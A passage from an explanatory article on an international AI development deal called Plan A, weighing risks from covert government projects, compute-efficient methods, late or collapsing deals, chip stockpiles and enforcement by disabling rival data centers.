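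Another critic would let only vetted researchers see new methods, and would station Chinese officials in American laboratories and American officials in Chinese ones. But the two governments most able to cheat would then know about any dangerous method and could use it secretly.

Small experiments might also lead to a method so efficient that the chip shortage no longer matters. One reader of *Additional research for Plan A* points out that the human brain may perform about 10^15 operations per second. By that measure, the 1.5 million hidden H100-equivalents in the team's median estimate would have the raw computing power of more than a million brains. The estimate for the brain is very uncertain, and having enough computing power doesn't mean that such a method is within reach. Members of the team reply that sudden leaps of this kind have been rare, and that people have long tried to imitate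 the brain.

Once a deal is in force, declared developers would be forbidden to use such a method at full speed, but a covert project could ignore that limit. Kokotajlo's argument in the 80,000 Hours interview, that unrestrained companies would get even more out of the method, therefore doesn't apply. A method that needs little compute is probably the most serious threat to Plan A's estimate, and also the hardest to quantify.

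### Late deals and broken ones

The deal's start date matters because a government can hide AI models as well as chips. *Additional research for Plan A* says that covert projects are "much more worrying" if the deal begins once AI can do all of a company's coding. The scenario's deal begins a year before that point, and the team thinks an earlier start would be even better.

A real deal might easily come later than the scenario's. According to Rodriguez and Cox (2026), who summarize the interview, Kokotajlo's median estimate is that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028, before the scenario's deal takes effect. They also report that the authors give Plan A, or something like it, only a 5 to 20 percent chance. A government that joined after that automation could hide a finished AI system that can do AI research, though it would still need chips to run many copies.

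A deal can also make things worse if it breaks down. Tom Davidson, who wrote with Eth about feedback loops, warns that Plan A builds up "dry tinder", a growing stock of chips that the rules keep away from the most dangerous research. If the deal collapsed, governments could redirect them all to that research at once. Kokotajlo accepts the problem, and says developers who were a year from superintelligence in 2029 might be only a month away in 2033 because they would have so many more chips.

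A covert project's sponsor could therefore spend the years of the deal secretly developing better methods, then break the deal and use them to finish the work in its declared data centers. Under the formula, a hundred times as many chips would make the project ten times faster.

Plan A proposes that each side be able to destroy the data centers the other builds after the deal begins. Chips could stop working unless they received regular codes from the rival country. Or the United States could build its new data centers in Mongolia and China could build its own in Canada, so that each could seize the other's with less risk of starting a wider war. Davidson doubts that this would deter a violator. If the United States destroyed China's data centers, it would lose its own in return, and China might bet that the United States wouldn't accept that damage to its economy. Kokotajlo replies that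 the damage is meant to be very high, so that governments use this option only against something worse. But he expects economies to depend more on AI every year, which would make the threat less believable over time.

*Additional research for Plan A* also considers a version that limits the supply of chips instead of improvements in methods. This version would leave less idle capacity to seize and be easier to enforce. One participant in the announcement's discussion thinks limiting chips alone might gain 15 to 30 years. But more of the remaining progress would then come from better methods, which a covert project could also use if developers published them.
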